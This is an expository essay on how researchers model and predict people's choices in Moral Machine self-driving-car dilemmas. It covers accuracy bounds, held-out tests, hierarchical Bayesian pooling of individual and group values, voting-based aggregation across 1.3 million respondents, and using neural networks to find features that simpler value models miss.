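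Here $E$ is the error of a naive rule, of the model, and of the best possible predictor. If the naive rule is to guess at random, the Moral Machine network has closed 26.8 of the 30.4 points between 50% and the empirical upper bound, so it is 88% complete. Its true completeness is probably higher, because the bound is probably too high. In other fields, Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, while the best model they tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was 24% complete.

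Completeness also depends on the choice of score. In the two-dilemma example, the model that gives each majority answer a 75% probability is 100% complete by accuracy but 67% complete by log loss.

### When the model knows who is answering

A model that uses information about individual respondents can exceed the empirical upper bound. If the 60 to 40 split in dilemma A comes from people who each follow a fixed rule, a model that has learned those rules from their earlier answers could predict all 100 choices. If each person instead had a 60% chance of saving the left party, the upper bound would remain 60%. Real respondents are presumably somewhere in between. Researchers could estimate how consistent they are by giving them the same dilemma twice.

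Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, studied this ceiling with simulated respondents whose weights they had set. They compared their models with one that had each respondent's exact weights. Even that model made mistakes, because the respondents chose at random with the probabilities given by the logistic choice rule. When the researchers made the respondents always choose the outcome with the higher utility, the accuracy of the model with the exact weights rose to 100%.

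In practice, a modeller has to estimate a person's values from a few answers, and this can lose more accuracy than it gains. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) compares networks trained on one participant's answers with networks trained on everyone's, using 30 training examples. For one type of network, the personal version was 79% accurate and the collective version 77%, a difference well within the margin of error. For another type, the personal version was 67% accurate and the collective version 77%.

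### What was held out

Held-out accuracy supports different claims depending on what the modeller held out. Kim and colleagues fitted their model to each respondent's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. A good score on this test shows that a model can use some of a person's answers to predict the rest, but not that it can predict a stranger's answers. It also doesn't show that the model can predict the same person's answers a month later, since all thirteen answers came from the first session.

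A test on new people keeps all of their answers out of the training data. Wiedeman and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 3,000 simulated respondents in each of their datasets this way. If a model predicts the new people's answers well, that supports a claim about other members of the same population. For Moral Machine data, that population would be people who choose to visit the website, not the general public.

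To test a model on new dilemmas, the modeller has to put all the answers to a given dilemma in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a flexible model could do well by memorising the shares of answers for common dilemmas. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* describes such a split, in which the researchers sorted the dilemmas by number of answers, put them into groups of five, and randomly chose one from each group for testing. The network's 76.8% therefore applies to combinations of characters that were not in its training data. Those combinations used the same twenty characters, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would predict judgments about others, such as cyclists. A held-out lookup table can't be used with this split, because it would have no entry for any of the test dilemmas.

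Researchers can claim that a model works in a new country only if they leave that country out of the training data completely. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* fits separate weights for 137 countries, excluding any country where the model correctly predicted less than 50% of the choices it was trained on. This cutoff is a very lenient check that the fitting worked.

The most demanding tests evaluate a model on a different kind of experiment from those it was trained on. *Centaur* (2024) presents a language model trained on human choices from many psychology experiments, and reports its log loss on types of experiment absent from the training data, including one on moral decisions. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) distinguishes this kind of portability from accuracy, and says economic models are likely to be more portable than flexible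 machine learning algorithms. Similarly, a simple model of crash dilemmas could be less accurate than a neural network on new Moral Machine dilemmas but still predict choices in a driving simulator better.

Some accuracy figures measure agreement with modeled choices rather than held-out human choices. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports 98.2% accuracy on Moral Machine data from 1.3 million people. This is how often the system agreed with a vote that the researchers had computed from their models of those people, and it is not known how the people themselves would have voted.

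### AIC and BIC with millions of choices

AIC and BIC were designed for comparing models on the data used to fit them, where extra parameters always improve the fit. If a model has $k$ parameters and gives the $n$ observed choices a joint probability of $L$, then

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

The first term is the penalty for complexity. The second measures fit, and equals $2n$ times the log loss.

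The BIC's penalty for extra parameters can decide which model scores better in a small experiment. The simulator's four-second condition had 909 trials, so each parameter adds 6.8 to the BIC. The pairing model has 135 more parameters than the obstacle model, so its penalty is about 920 points larger. Its BIC was only about 790 points worse, so it fitted the data better and had the worse BIC only because of the penalty.

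With the Moral Machine data, the penalty for extra parameters is almost zero. The neural network has more than 3,000 parameters, and the basic choice model that combines characters with rules has 22. Spread over 15.2 million choices, 3,000 extra parameters add about 0.0004 per choice to the AIC and 0.003 to the BIC. Normalised for dataset size, the AIC was 0.999 for the network and 1.052 for the choice model, and almost all of this gap comes from the network's better fit. At this scale, AIC will favour a more complex model even if the improvement is too small to matter, and held-out log loss gives much the same information more directly.

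AIC can reveal improvements that accuracy misses, because it includes the log loss. When the researchers added interactions between pairs of features to their choice model, accuracy stayed at 76.4% but AIC fell from 1.019 to 1.003. The model's probabilities had improved, but the answer it rated more likely changed too rarely to affect accuracy.

### Why 92%, 77% and 64% are not a ranking

If nine dilemmas in ten split people 90 to 10 and the tenth splits them 60 to 40, a model that estimates every share correctly will have an accuracy of 87%. If only one in ten splits people 90 to 10 and the other nine split them 60 to 40, the same model will have an accuracy of 63%. Fudenberg and colleagues make a similar point about completeness, which also changes with the cases the experimenter includes.

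The driving simulator had many easy cases, such as the one pairing in nine that included an empty lane, whereas Gros and colleagues left out the easiest choices. The Moral Machine included both dilemmas between humans and pets, on which most people agree, and dilemmas between men and women, on which they are more divided.

Small changes to the data can affect the result. In their earlier paper, Agrawal and colleagues reported 77.4% for a network of the same size, using 12.5 million Moral Machine choices instead of 15.2 million. The simpler models also scored slightly higher in that paper, so the later set of choices was probably a little harder to predict.

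Accuracy also depends on how long people have to answer and how many answers they can give. When participants in the driving simulator had one second to decide instead of four, they made more slips, which no model can predict, and prediction accuracy fell. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which concerns choices between transplant patients, a small neural network fitted to each respondent was right 82% of the time when respondents had to pick a patient, and 76% when they could also say they were undecided. The 64% that Gros and colleagues reported excludes "no choice" answers, so it applies to choices between two options.

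## Estimating the values of individuals and groups

A respondent judges 13 dilemmas in one Moral Machine session, but the model that Kim and colleagues built has 18 weights. If the dilemmas are different enough from one another (linearly independent), some set of weights will reproduce all 13 answers, even if the respondent answered at random. A perfect fit to one person's answers is therefore no evidence that the weights describe that person.

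Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a choice model, picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. With so few answers, these weights tend to be too extreme. Suppose a respondent saves the younger side in both of the session's age dilemmas, and the sides differ by one unit of youth and nothing else. A weight of 1 on youth gives this pair of answers a probability of 53%, and a weight of 3 gives it 91%. Increasing the weight always makes the answers more probable, so the best-fitting weight is infinite, even though someone with a weight of 1 would answer this way more than half the time.

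Kim and colleagues compensate for having few answers from each person by also using other people's answers. If most members of a group moderately prefer to save the young, another member probably does too, and two answers from that person are not enough to conclude that their preference is extreme.

### A theory of how children learn

The idea comes from a theory of moral learning. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, ask how children learn to weigh one person's interests against another's when they see only a few examples of adults doing it, and how they can then judge cases involving people they have never met. They propose that children work out how much weight adults give to a handful of abstract principles. The paper uses six: concern for oneself, for kin, for one's own group, for everybody, for people with whom one exchanges favours, and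 for members of a wider cooperative community. The value that person $i$ places on the welfare of another person $j$ is then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_{p} w_i^{p}\, f^{p}(i,j)$$

where $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if principle $p$ applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i^p$ is the weight that $i$ gives to the principle, and $\phi_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as a particular fondness for $j$. Someone's sister might get the weights for kin, group and everybody. A child who has learned how much an adult values kin can guess how the adult will treat a newborn relative without ever having seen them together.

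Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also assume that members of a group resemble each other. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution centred on the group's average, and the learner infers the average and the individual weights at the same time. They tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. A learner that mostly observed its relatives and its own group quickly worked out their weights but remained very uncertain about the other group's. The simulations used no human data, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the exact mathematical forms provisional.

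Kleiman-Weiner and Tenenbaum, who helped develop the theory, also worked on the Moral Machine model. The model has the same structure as the theory, but its principles are features such as being elderly or being a doctor. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, points out that Kim and colleagues left out the extra term $\phi$. Anything outside the 18 features that sways a respondent therefore counts as noise.

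### The group and its members

In the model of Kim and colleagues, the list of weights for respondent $i$ in group $g$ follows

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The group could be a country, a culture or a region. The list $w^g$ holds the group's average weight on each of the 18 features. The diagonal of the 18-by-18 covariance matrix $\Sigma^g$ gives the variance of each weight, which is larger when members disagree more about that feature. The other entries describe how pairs of weights vary together. Kim and colleagues expect, for example, that a culture that highly values infants will also value pregnancy. If the data show this link, a respondent's choice about a baby also shifts the estimate of their weight on pregnancy, even if pregnancy did not come up in their session. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had set all these covariances to zero for simplicity.

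Bayes' rule then gives the probability of any set of values for the unknowns, given the dilemmas $\mathbf{\Theta}$ and the answers $\mathbf{Y}$:

$$P(\mathbf{w}, w^g, \Sigma^g \mid \mathbf{\Theta}, \mathbf{Y}) \propto P(\mathbf{Y} \mid \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{\Theta})\; P(\mathbf{w} \mid w^g, \Sigma^g)\; P(w^g)\; P(\Sigma^g)$$

The left-hand side is the posterior. The first factor on the right is the probability of each answer under the logistic choice rule, multiplied over all answers from all respondents. The second factor is the probability of drawing those individual weights from that group. Weights that explain one person's answers slightly better but make that person very different from the rest of the group therefore have a lower posterior probability.

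The last two factors are the priors, which express what the modeller considers plausible before seeing any answers. Kim and colleagues chose $w^g \sim \text{Normal}(0, \Sigma^g)$ for the group's averages. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary member who gives every feature a weight of zero, which pulls the averages a fifth of the way towards zero in a group of four but has little effect in a group of 99. For the correlations between weights, they used the LKJ prior, a standard distribution over tables of correlations, with its parameter $\eta$ set to 2. With 18 features, this prior puts more than nine in ten correlations between −0.4 and 0.4, so the model needs a fair amount of data to infer a strong correlation.

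Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents in Denmark. The model has 1,782 individual weights for these people, plus 18 averages and 171 variances and covariances, so it has more unknowns than answers. The weights can be estimated only because the model assumes they come from a shared distribution. Kim and colleagues plot the weights of three of the Danes, which vary noticeably. They did not test predictions on the Danish sample, so we cannot tell from it how much of this variation is real.

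### Partial pooling with one weight

Statisticians call the compromise between a person's own answers and the group's values partial pooling. Suppose that a group's average weight on youth is $m = 0.5$ and that its members' true weights have a variance of $\tau^2 = 0.25$. One respondent's answers, taken alone, give an estimate of $y = 1.5$ with an error variance of $\sigma^2 = 0.75$. The combined estimate counts each source in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

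$$\hat{w} = \frac{m/\tau^2 + y/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/\sigma^2} = \frac{0.5/0.25 + 1.5/0.75}{1/0.25 + 1/0.75} = \frac{4}{5.33} = 0.75$$

The model's estimate of the respondent's weight on youth is a quarter of the way from the group's average to the estimate based on the respondent's answers alone. If two parties differ only by one unit of youth, the model predicts a 68% chance that the respondent will save the younger one. The prediction would be 62% using only the group's average and 82% using only the respondent's answers.

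More answers from the respondent would give the personal estimate more weight. With four times as many, the error variance would fall to about 0.19, and the same personal estimate of 1.5 would produce a combined estimate of 1.07. But even the original error variance of 0.75 would take about nine dilemmas that isolate age, and a Moral Machine session has two. With two, the error variance is at least 2, and the combined estimate moves at most a ninth of the way from the group's average toward the personal estimate.

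In the same example, using only each person's own estimate would give an average squared error of 0.75. Using the group's average for everyone would reduce the error to 0.25, and partial pooling would reduce it to 0.19. Most of the improvement comes from using the group's average, and each person's own answers add a little more.

Partial pooling reduces the error across the whole group, but it makes the estimates worse for some unusual people. If the respondent's true weight is 1.5, for example, the estimate will on average be 0.75.

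### What pooling adds to predictions

To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had finished at least one session and kept the first 13 answers from each. They then sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights | Other people's answers |
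|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 characters and situational factors | One set for everyone | Fully pooled |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 shared features | One set for everyone | Fully pooled |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 shared features | One set per person | Ignored |
| Hierarchical model | 18 shared features | One set per person | Partially pooled |

The hierarchical model's accuracy rose consistently as the groups grew. Accuracy also rose for benchmarks 1 and 2, but not for benchmark 3, because adding people to the sample gives it no information about anyone else. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 to grouping characters into features. They attribute the hierarchical model's lead over benchmark 2 to individual weights, and its lead over benchmark 3 to pooling. They plot the accuracies as curves but don't quantify these gaps.

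The hierarchical model's lead over benchmarks 2 and 3 may be partly due to correlations between weights, which only it includes. Benchmark 3 is also at a disadvantage because its prior pulls every weight towards zero rather than towards the group's average, which is a much better starting point. When someone has given only eight answers, the benchmark's predictions lean towards indifference between saving a person and saving a cat.

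The small samples are another problem. Four people provide only 20 answers to predict, so each answer changes the accuracy by five percentage points. With 128 people there are 640 answers, and the standard error for a single sample is still nearly two points. Kim and colleagues also treated each sample as one group, wherever its members lived, so the results support pooling visitors to the website but do not show that sorting them by country helps.

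Sivill fitted the same type of model to data from Faulhaber and colleagues' driving simulation, in which 201 people each faced 24 test scenarios with obstacles such as a boy, an old man and a kneeling man. The model predicted 82% of held-out choices correctly. It did better than a model with one set of weights for everyone and a model that gave every feature the same weight. This independently supports the approach, but the prediction task was easier than the Moral Machine's because Sivill's model had only six features and each participant answered almost twice as many dilemmas.

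Changing the priors also changed the accuracy. Sivill reports that Kim and colleagues used a narrow prior for how much people differ. Sivill replaced it with a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows for very large differences, and the accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount. Lowering $\eta$ from 2 to 1, which makes strong correlations more plausible, also improved accuracy. The result was this sensitive to the prior with 24 answers about six features, so it is probably more sensitive with 13 answers about 18 features.

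Sivill got the highest accuracy, 85.5%, by adding participants' stated beliefs to the model. Participants had rated general statements from one to seven, including "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others". Sivill centred each person's prior halfway between the group's average and that person's stated beliefs. However, the accuracy varied a lot depending on how Sivill split the data. Participants had also filled in the questionnaire after driving, so some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to match what they had just done. Beliefs collected before driving might improve accuracy less.

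The list of features becomes a problem outside crash dilemmas. Sivill tried the model on 20 more complex dilemmas, with topics ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy improved with up to seven features and then declined, and the fitting procedure failed to converge with eleven.

### Slow answers

Kim and colleagues attribute the slower answers in closely balanced dilemmas to hesitation, but other explanations are possible. For example, dilemmas with many characters take longer to look at, and answers to them may also be harder to predict. The researchers did exclude answers that took more than two minutes, because respondents could leave the website and come back.

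If response times do reflect how close a decision was, they add information that the choice alone doesn't provide. Suppose two people both save a girl over an elderly woman, one after two seconds and the other after twenty. The first person probably gives more weight to youth. *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, Kim's 2018 master's thesis, lists response times as one of three aids to inferring values from few answers, along with shared features and the link between individuals and their society.

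*Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma* (Kim, Pescetelli and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) models reaction times and choices together. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. It builds up faster when the weighted features favour one outcome more strongly. A modeller still has to allow for people who answer quickly because they are not paying attention.

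### Averaging 1.3 million voters

A modeller can also use fitted values to predict what a whole population would choose if it could vote on each dilemma as it arose. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* did this with 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices from 1,303,778 people. It fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model with 23 features to each person separately, then averaged everyone's weights into a single model. The system uses the average weights to calculate the utility of each outcome in a dilemma and picks the outcome with the highest utility. The averaging is done in advance because a car would not have time to consult over a million models before a crash.

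Each person had given about 14 answers, far too few to determine 23 weights. The researchers used maximum likelihood, and their description of the method includes no group distribution to constrain the estimates. They tested the effect of limited data on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features, the group's choice among five options matched the correct one 84.3% of the time when each voter gave 30 answers and 92.4% when each gave 100. Doubling the number of features to 20 lowered these figures to 74.6% and 88.2%. The Moral Machine has more features and fewer answers per person than any of these simulations.

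The researchers acknowledge the problem but expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. Their simulations give some support for this, since doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the accuracy with ten features and 30 answers from 84.3% to 89.3%. However, averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. They also mention two remedies, which are to use the shared distribution that Kim and colleagues use and to ask people more questions. In a related project on distributing donated food, many participants compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

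For the Moral Machine data, the system's agreement with a vote among the individual models measures only how much accuracy is lost by averaging those models. This agreement fell from 98.2% with two options to 95.1% with ten in tests on 3,000 generated dilemmas.

### When voting rules agree

With only two outcomes, the common voting rules all come down to a majority vote. With three, they can disagree. Suppose that a car can go left, straight on or right, and that voters rank the outcomes like this:

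| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Left | Straight | Right |
| 35% | Right | Straight | Left |
| 25% | Straight | Right | Left |

Left wins under plurality voting, which counts only first choices. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Straight wins under this rule with 125 points per 100 voters, followed by right with 95 and left with 80. Straight would also beat either other option in a two-way vote.

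*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* proves that many common voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count, agree under a condition called swap-dominance. Outcome A swap-dominates outcome B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. If all the outcomes can be put in order this way, the top one wins or ties for first place under these rules.

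The voters in the table do not meet this condition. Forty per cent rank the outcomes left, straight, right, and nobody ranks them straight, left, right, which favours left over straight. But 35% rank them right, straight, left, and nobody ranks them right, left, straight, which favours straight over left, so neither left nor straight swap-dominates the other.

The averaged model always meets the condition. It gives each outcome one average utility plus random noise of the same size, so a ranking that places the better of two outcomes higher is never less likely than the same ranking with the two swapped. The system can therefore pick the outcome with the highest average utility without choosing between voting rules. However, the condition holds because the model combines everyone into one average, and the 1.3 million people could still have rankings that conflict like those in the table.

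*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) studies two less demanding ways for A to dominate B. Under pairwise majority, A dominates B if at least as many voters prefer A to B as prefer B to A. Under position dominance, A dominates B if at least as many voters rank A first as rank B first, at least as many rank A in their top two as rank B there, and so on. The paper shows that when a model of preferences puts all the outcomes in a consistent order by one of these standards, many well-known rules again select the same winner.

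Real preferences may have no such order. A majority can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on preferences, seven established rules can select an outcome and leave out another that beats or ties with it in a two-way vote.

### An average that describes nobody

Suppose that half of a population gives youth a weight of 2 and the other half gives it −2, while everyone gives crossing legally a weight of 1. The average weights are 0 for youth and 1 for legality. They describe someone who ignores age completely, and there is no such person in the population. Here is what happens when a young pedestrian is crossing legally and an old one is crossing illegally:

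| | Utility difference in favour of the young | Share saving the young |
|---|---|---|
| Half that favours the young | 3 | 95% |
| Half that favours the old | −1 | 27% |
| Whole population | | 61% |
| Averaged model | 1 | 73% |

The averaged model is wrong about both halves, and its prediction for the whole population is 12 points too high.

Averaging voters' weights can reverse the group's choice, because people with larger weights have more influence. If 60% of voters give youth a weight of 2 and 40% give it −4, the average is −0.4. In a dilemma that differs only in age, the averaged model saves the old, but 54% of the voters would save the young. Weights also grow when people answer more consistently, so a consistent respondent can have more influence than an inconsistent one who cares just as much. The 98.2% agreement suggests that such reversals are rare among the fitted Moral Machine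 voters, although 14 answers give only a rough estimate of each voter's weights.

The hierarchical model avoids treating everyone as the average person, but its single bell curve still describes a divided group poorly, because it assumes that weights near the average are the most common. In the evenly divided population, the average is near zero, and nobody has a weight near zero. "A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" suggests summarising voters with a mixture of several models instead of one.

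With a mixture, very few answers could be enough to tell which of the two camps someone belongs to. If someone saves the young in two dilemmas that differ only in age, they have a 98% chance of belonging to the camp that favours the young, and their expected weight is 1.9. A bell curve with the same average and variance gives a most likely weight of about 1.5. The researchers left open how to fit the mixture and how to combine its parts into one decision without slowing the system down.

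### Policies that many countries would accept

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* keeps the voters' values separate and looks for policies that most of them could accept. Its voters are the 137 countries, each represented by its 24 fitted weights. Because the researchers excluded countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios, they had far more data for each voter than a single session provides. The drawback is that one set of weights must represent everyone in a country.

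A policy in this study is another list of 24 weights, which a car could use to choose between two outcomes. For each simulated election, the researchers generated 100 policies at random. They scored each policy for each country by multiplying each of the policy's weights by the country's corresponding weight and adding up the results. In half the elections, each country approved its 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring policies. In the other half, it approved any policy that matched its own choice in more than half of the random dilemmas on which it had a strong opinion. Both methods ignore the overall size of a country's weights, so countries with more consistent respondents do not get extra influence.

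The researchers give three reasons to reject a policy: too few voters approve of it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better policy is available. A simple majority requirement addresses only the first. Their main proposal, the approval-weighted veto core, also lets a minority block a policy if all its members disapprove of it and agree that enough other policies are better. Suppose there are 100 policies, and 100 countries approve of one of them while 37 do not. The 37 can block it if they all prefer the same 64 or more policies to it. The fewer countries approve of a policy, the easier it is to block, and if more than half disapprove, they can always block it.

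The researchers ran 60 elections with the Moral Machine weights. In the median election, the least popular policy accepted had the support of 52% of countries under majority approval and 61% under the approval-weighted veto core. Every election included at least one policy that all countries approved. When the researchers added a rule that removes policies if clearly better ones exist, only unanimously approved policies remained.

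The unanimity is striking because in some elections each country could approve only 20 of the 100 policies. If the countries' values were unrelated, there would be practically no chance of all 137 approving the same one, so their fitted weights must have a lot in common. Some of this agreement probably reflects uncontroversial values, since a random policy that gives people far more weight than pets should score well almost everywhere.

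The agreement is also between countries, not individuals. If a country's respondents are split into two camps, its single set of weights may describe neither, but the country still gets one vote. Nobody in these countries saw the policies, so the approvals are predictions from the fitted weights.

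## Neural networks and what simple value models miss

The models of people, groups and countries all use features that a modeller chose. If people respond to something the modeller left out, better estimates of the weights cannot correct the omission. A neural network can reveal such omissions because it learns its own combinations of characters and circumstances. If it predicts a dilemma well and the simple model does not, the simple model is probably missing something.

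### What a flexible network estimates

The network in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* has 42 inputs: the number of each of the twenty characters on the left and on the right, the side the car is heading for, and the crossing signal. These feed into three layers of 32 units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, replaces a negative total with zero and passes the result on. Units in later layers can therefore respond to combinations, such as only people on one side and only pets on the other.

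Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its log loss. If 75% of people save the left side in some dilemma, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss is 75%. With enough units and enough data, the network should come close to the true share in every dilemma. Its accuracy on new dilemmas then estimates how predictable choices are without information about who is answering. A lookup table estimates each dilemma's share from the answers to that dilemma alone, whereas a network's estimate for a dilemma with only three recorded answers also draws on thousands of answers to similar dilemmas.

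Agrawal and colleagues found that their neural network predicted choices better than the simple models only when it was trained on around 100,000 choices or more. With datasets the size of a large laboratory experiment, the simple models were more accurate.

The estimate also applies only to the kind of question in the training data. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models of many sizes on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. When they tested eight of these models on new participants in the same experiments, the log losses all fell between 0.509 and 0.537, which suggests a ceiling on performance. On 18 other experiments, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Oh and Gobet conclude that such a ceiling is trustworthy for the experiments in the training data but hasn't been validated beyond them. They add that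 models can level off because of a limit in the training method, so a plateau doesn't prove that the remaining variation in people's choices is unpredictable.

### Comparing the simple model with the network

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* proposes improving a simple model by comparing its predictions with a neural network's. The common approach is to look for patterns in the simple model's largest errors, but in a very large dataset those errors often come from noise in the data. The researchers instead list the dilemmas where the two models disagree most, look for a pattern, add a feature that captures it, refit the simple model and repeat.

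Let $f(x)$ be the true share of people who would save the left side in dilemma $x$, and $y$ the observed share, which differs from $f(x)$ by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $g(x)$ be the simple model's prediction and $\hat f(x)$ the network's. The average squared gap between the simple model and the data is

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

so it mixes the model's real error with noise. Comparing the model with the network removes the noise but brings in the network's own errors:

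$$E[(\hat f-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + E[2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2]$$

The researchers prefer the network as a guide when the part it adds is smaller than the noise:

$$E[2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2] < \sigma^2$$

The second term on the left is the network's mean squared error. The first depends on whether the network and the simple model tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, the first term averages zero, and the condition is that the network is closer to the truth than the data are. But if the network copied the simple model exactly, the left side would be negative and the condition would hold, even though we would learn nothing from the comparison. The inequality is therefore a useful test only if the network doesn't share the simple model's mistakes.

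If the true share is 75%, the observed share has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points with 100 answers and 0.4 points with 10,000. A network that is typically off by 2 points is therefore more accurate than the observed share when there are 100 answers, but less accurate when there are 10,000. The network helps most with the many dilemmas that have few answers.

Nobody knows the true shares in the Moral Machine, so the researchers could not check the inequality directly. They took the network's better predictions as a sign that they had enough data. This test is looser, because a network can predict better than the simple model and still be further from the truth than the observed shares are. In a simulation with a known true function, however, the gaps between the simple model and the network tracked the simple model's real errors better once the network's error fell below the noise.

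In one dilemma, 99.4% of respondents appeared to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, both in line with similar dilemmas. This was the simple model's largest disagreement with the data, and it remained the largest after every round of improvements. Someone who trusted the data would have looked for a feature that makes people prefer pets to humans. But chance could not turn a true share of about 17% into 99.4% among 649 respondents, so the cause was probably a fault in the data rather than the random noise in the formula. The network still helped because it had learned from many similar dilemmas.

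### Four rounds of added features

The researchers used 15,226,477 choices between two groups of pedestrians. One starting model had only two rules, a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for pedestrians crossing illegally. Another added up a value for each character. A hybrid combined the two models and had 22 weights.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.630 | 0.631 |
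| Added-up values | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Both | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Round 1: six contrasts between groups | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Round 2: finer contrasts | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Round 3: contrasts combined with the signal or the car's course | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Round 4: contrasts combined with both | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Empirical upper bound | 0.804 | 0.890 |

Many of the largest differences between the hybrid's predictions and the network's involved a person crossing illegally and a pet crossing legally. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, while a cat crosses legally in the other lane. In the data, 78% saved the woman. The network predicted 80%. The simple model predicted 41% because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat.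 Most people apparently save the human regardless of the signal or the car's course, so the researchers added a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals.

Another group of large disagreements involved old and young characters. Species and age were two of the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers used to construct dilemmas, so the researchers added all six as features. Giving the same features to the network improved its predictions when data were scarce but made no difference with the full dataset, which suggests that the network had already learned them from the data.

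An automatic search for interactions did less well. The researchers started with every combination of two or three of the original features and repeatedly removed those whose weights might be zero, which cut 1,562 features to 181. The resulting model was 75.8% accurate, worse than even the first round of the other method. Identifying a dilemma as one between humans and animals requires checking all twenty characters, which no combination of three features can do.

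In the second round, the researchers added contrasts such as doctors versus other people and split age into children, adults and elderly people. In the last two rounds, they let each contrast depend on the signal and the car's course. They stopped when the scores came closest to the network's, so the tie at 76.8% partly reflects when they chose to stop.

The final model is also harder to interpret than the initial one. It has more than 200 weights, and many of its features overlap. For example, the car is always heading for one side or the other, so the separate weights for each course already cover a general preference for humans over animals. Many sets of weights would therefore make the same predictions. Individual weights can also be misleading on their own. The model gives a man a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, but these figures leave out the contrast between humans and animals, which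 is weighted separately.

Finding patterns by eye is slow, and training a network for each new topic takes a large dataset. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, tried to remove both obstacles. They replaced the purpose-built network with Centaur, the language model trained on many psychology experiments, and had another language model rewrite the simple model's code based on the choices the simple model predicted badly. In a task where people judged products from expert ratings, five rounds brought the average AIC to 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, and the best version reached 71.7. They did not test the method on moral dilemmas.

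### Testing three patterns on new people

A search through 15 million answers can find patterns that exist only in that dataset. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* registered predictions about three patterns before testing them on new people. The study recruited 2,086 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant judged 28 dilemmas, including five attention checks in which one option saved everybody and the other killed everybody.

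**Criminals and dogs.** After the researchers added the priority for humans over animals, the simple model started to go wrong when all the humans were criminals. It needed another feature to cancel part of that priority. Suppose that the car is heading for a man, a dog is in the other lane and there is no signal. With the final weights, the utility difference in favour of saving the man is

$$0.339 - 0.333 - 0.427 + 1.034 + 0.828 = 1.441$$

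The terms are the man's weight, the dog's weight, the penalty for swerving, the priority for humans over animals, and the extra priority for humans in the car's path. The predicted share saving the man is 81%, and the observed share was 79%. When a criminal replaces the man, the first weight is −0.093 and the separate criminal features subtract another 1.154. The total falls to −0.145, which gives a predicted share of 46%, and the observed share was 44%. The separate features account for almost three-quarters of the drop, and the criminal's lower weight accounts for the rest.

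Participants in the experiment chose between saving a dog and saving a person, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than the other three in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant. A low weight on criminals would produce the same result even if criminals kept their priority over animals. The evidence that they lose this priority comes from the model, which needed both the low weight and the loss of priority.

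The effect was much smaller among the new participants. In the example with no signal, 68% of them saved the criminal, 24 points more than in the Moral Machine, while 85% saved the ordinary man, only six points more.

The researchers describe the pattern as dehumanization, but evidence on punishment suggests another explanation. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, found that punishment decisions depended on how far people credited criminals with socially desirable traits rather than uniquely human ones. Respondents may therefore have thought the criminals were bad people without thinking them any less human. Predicting choices doesn't require knowing which explanation is correct.

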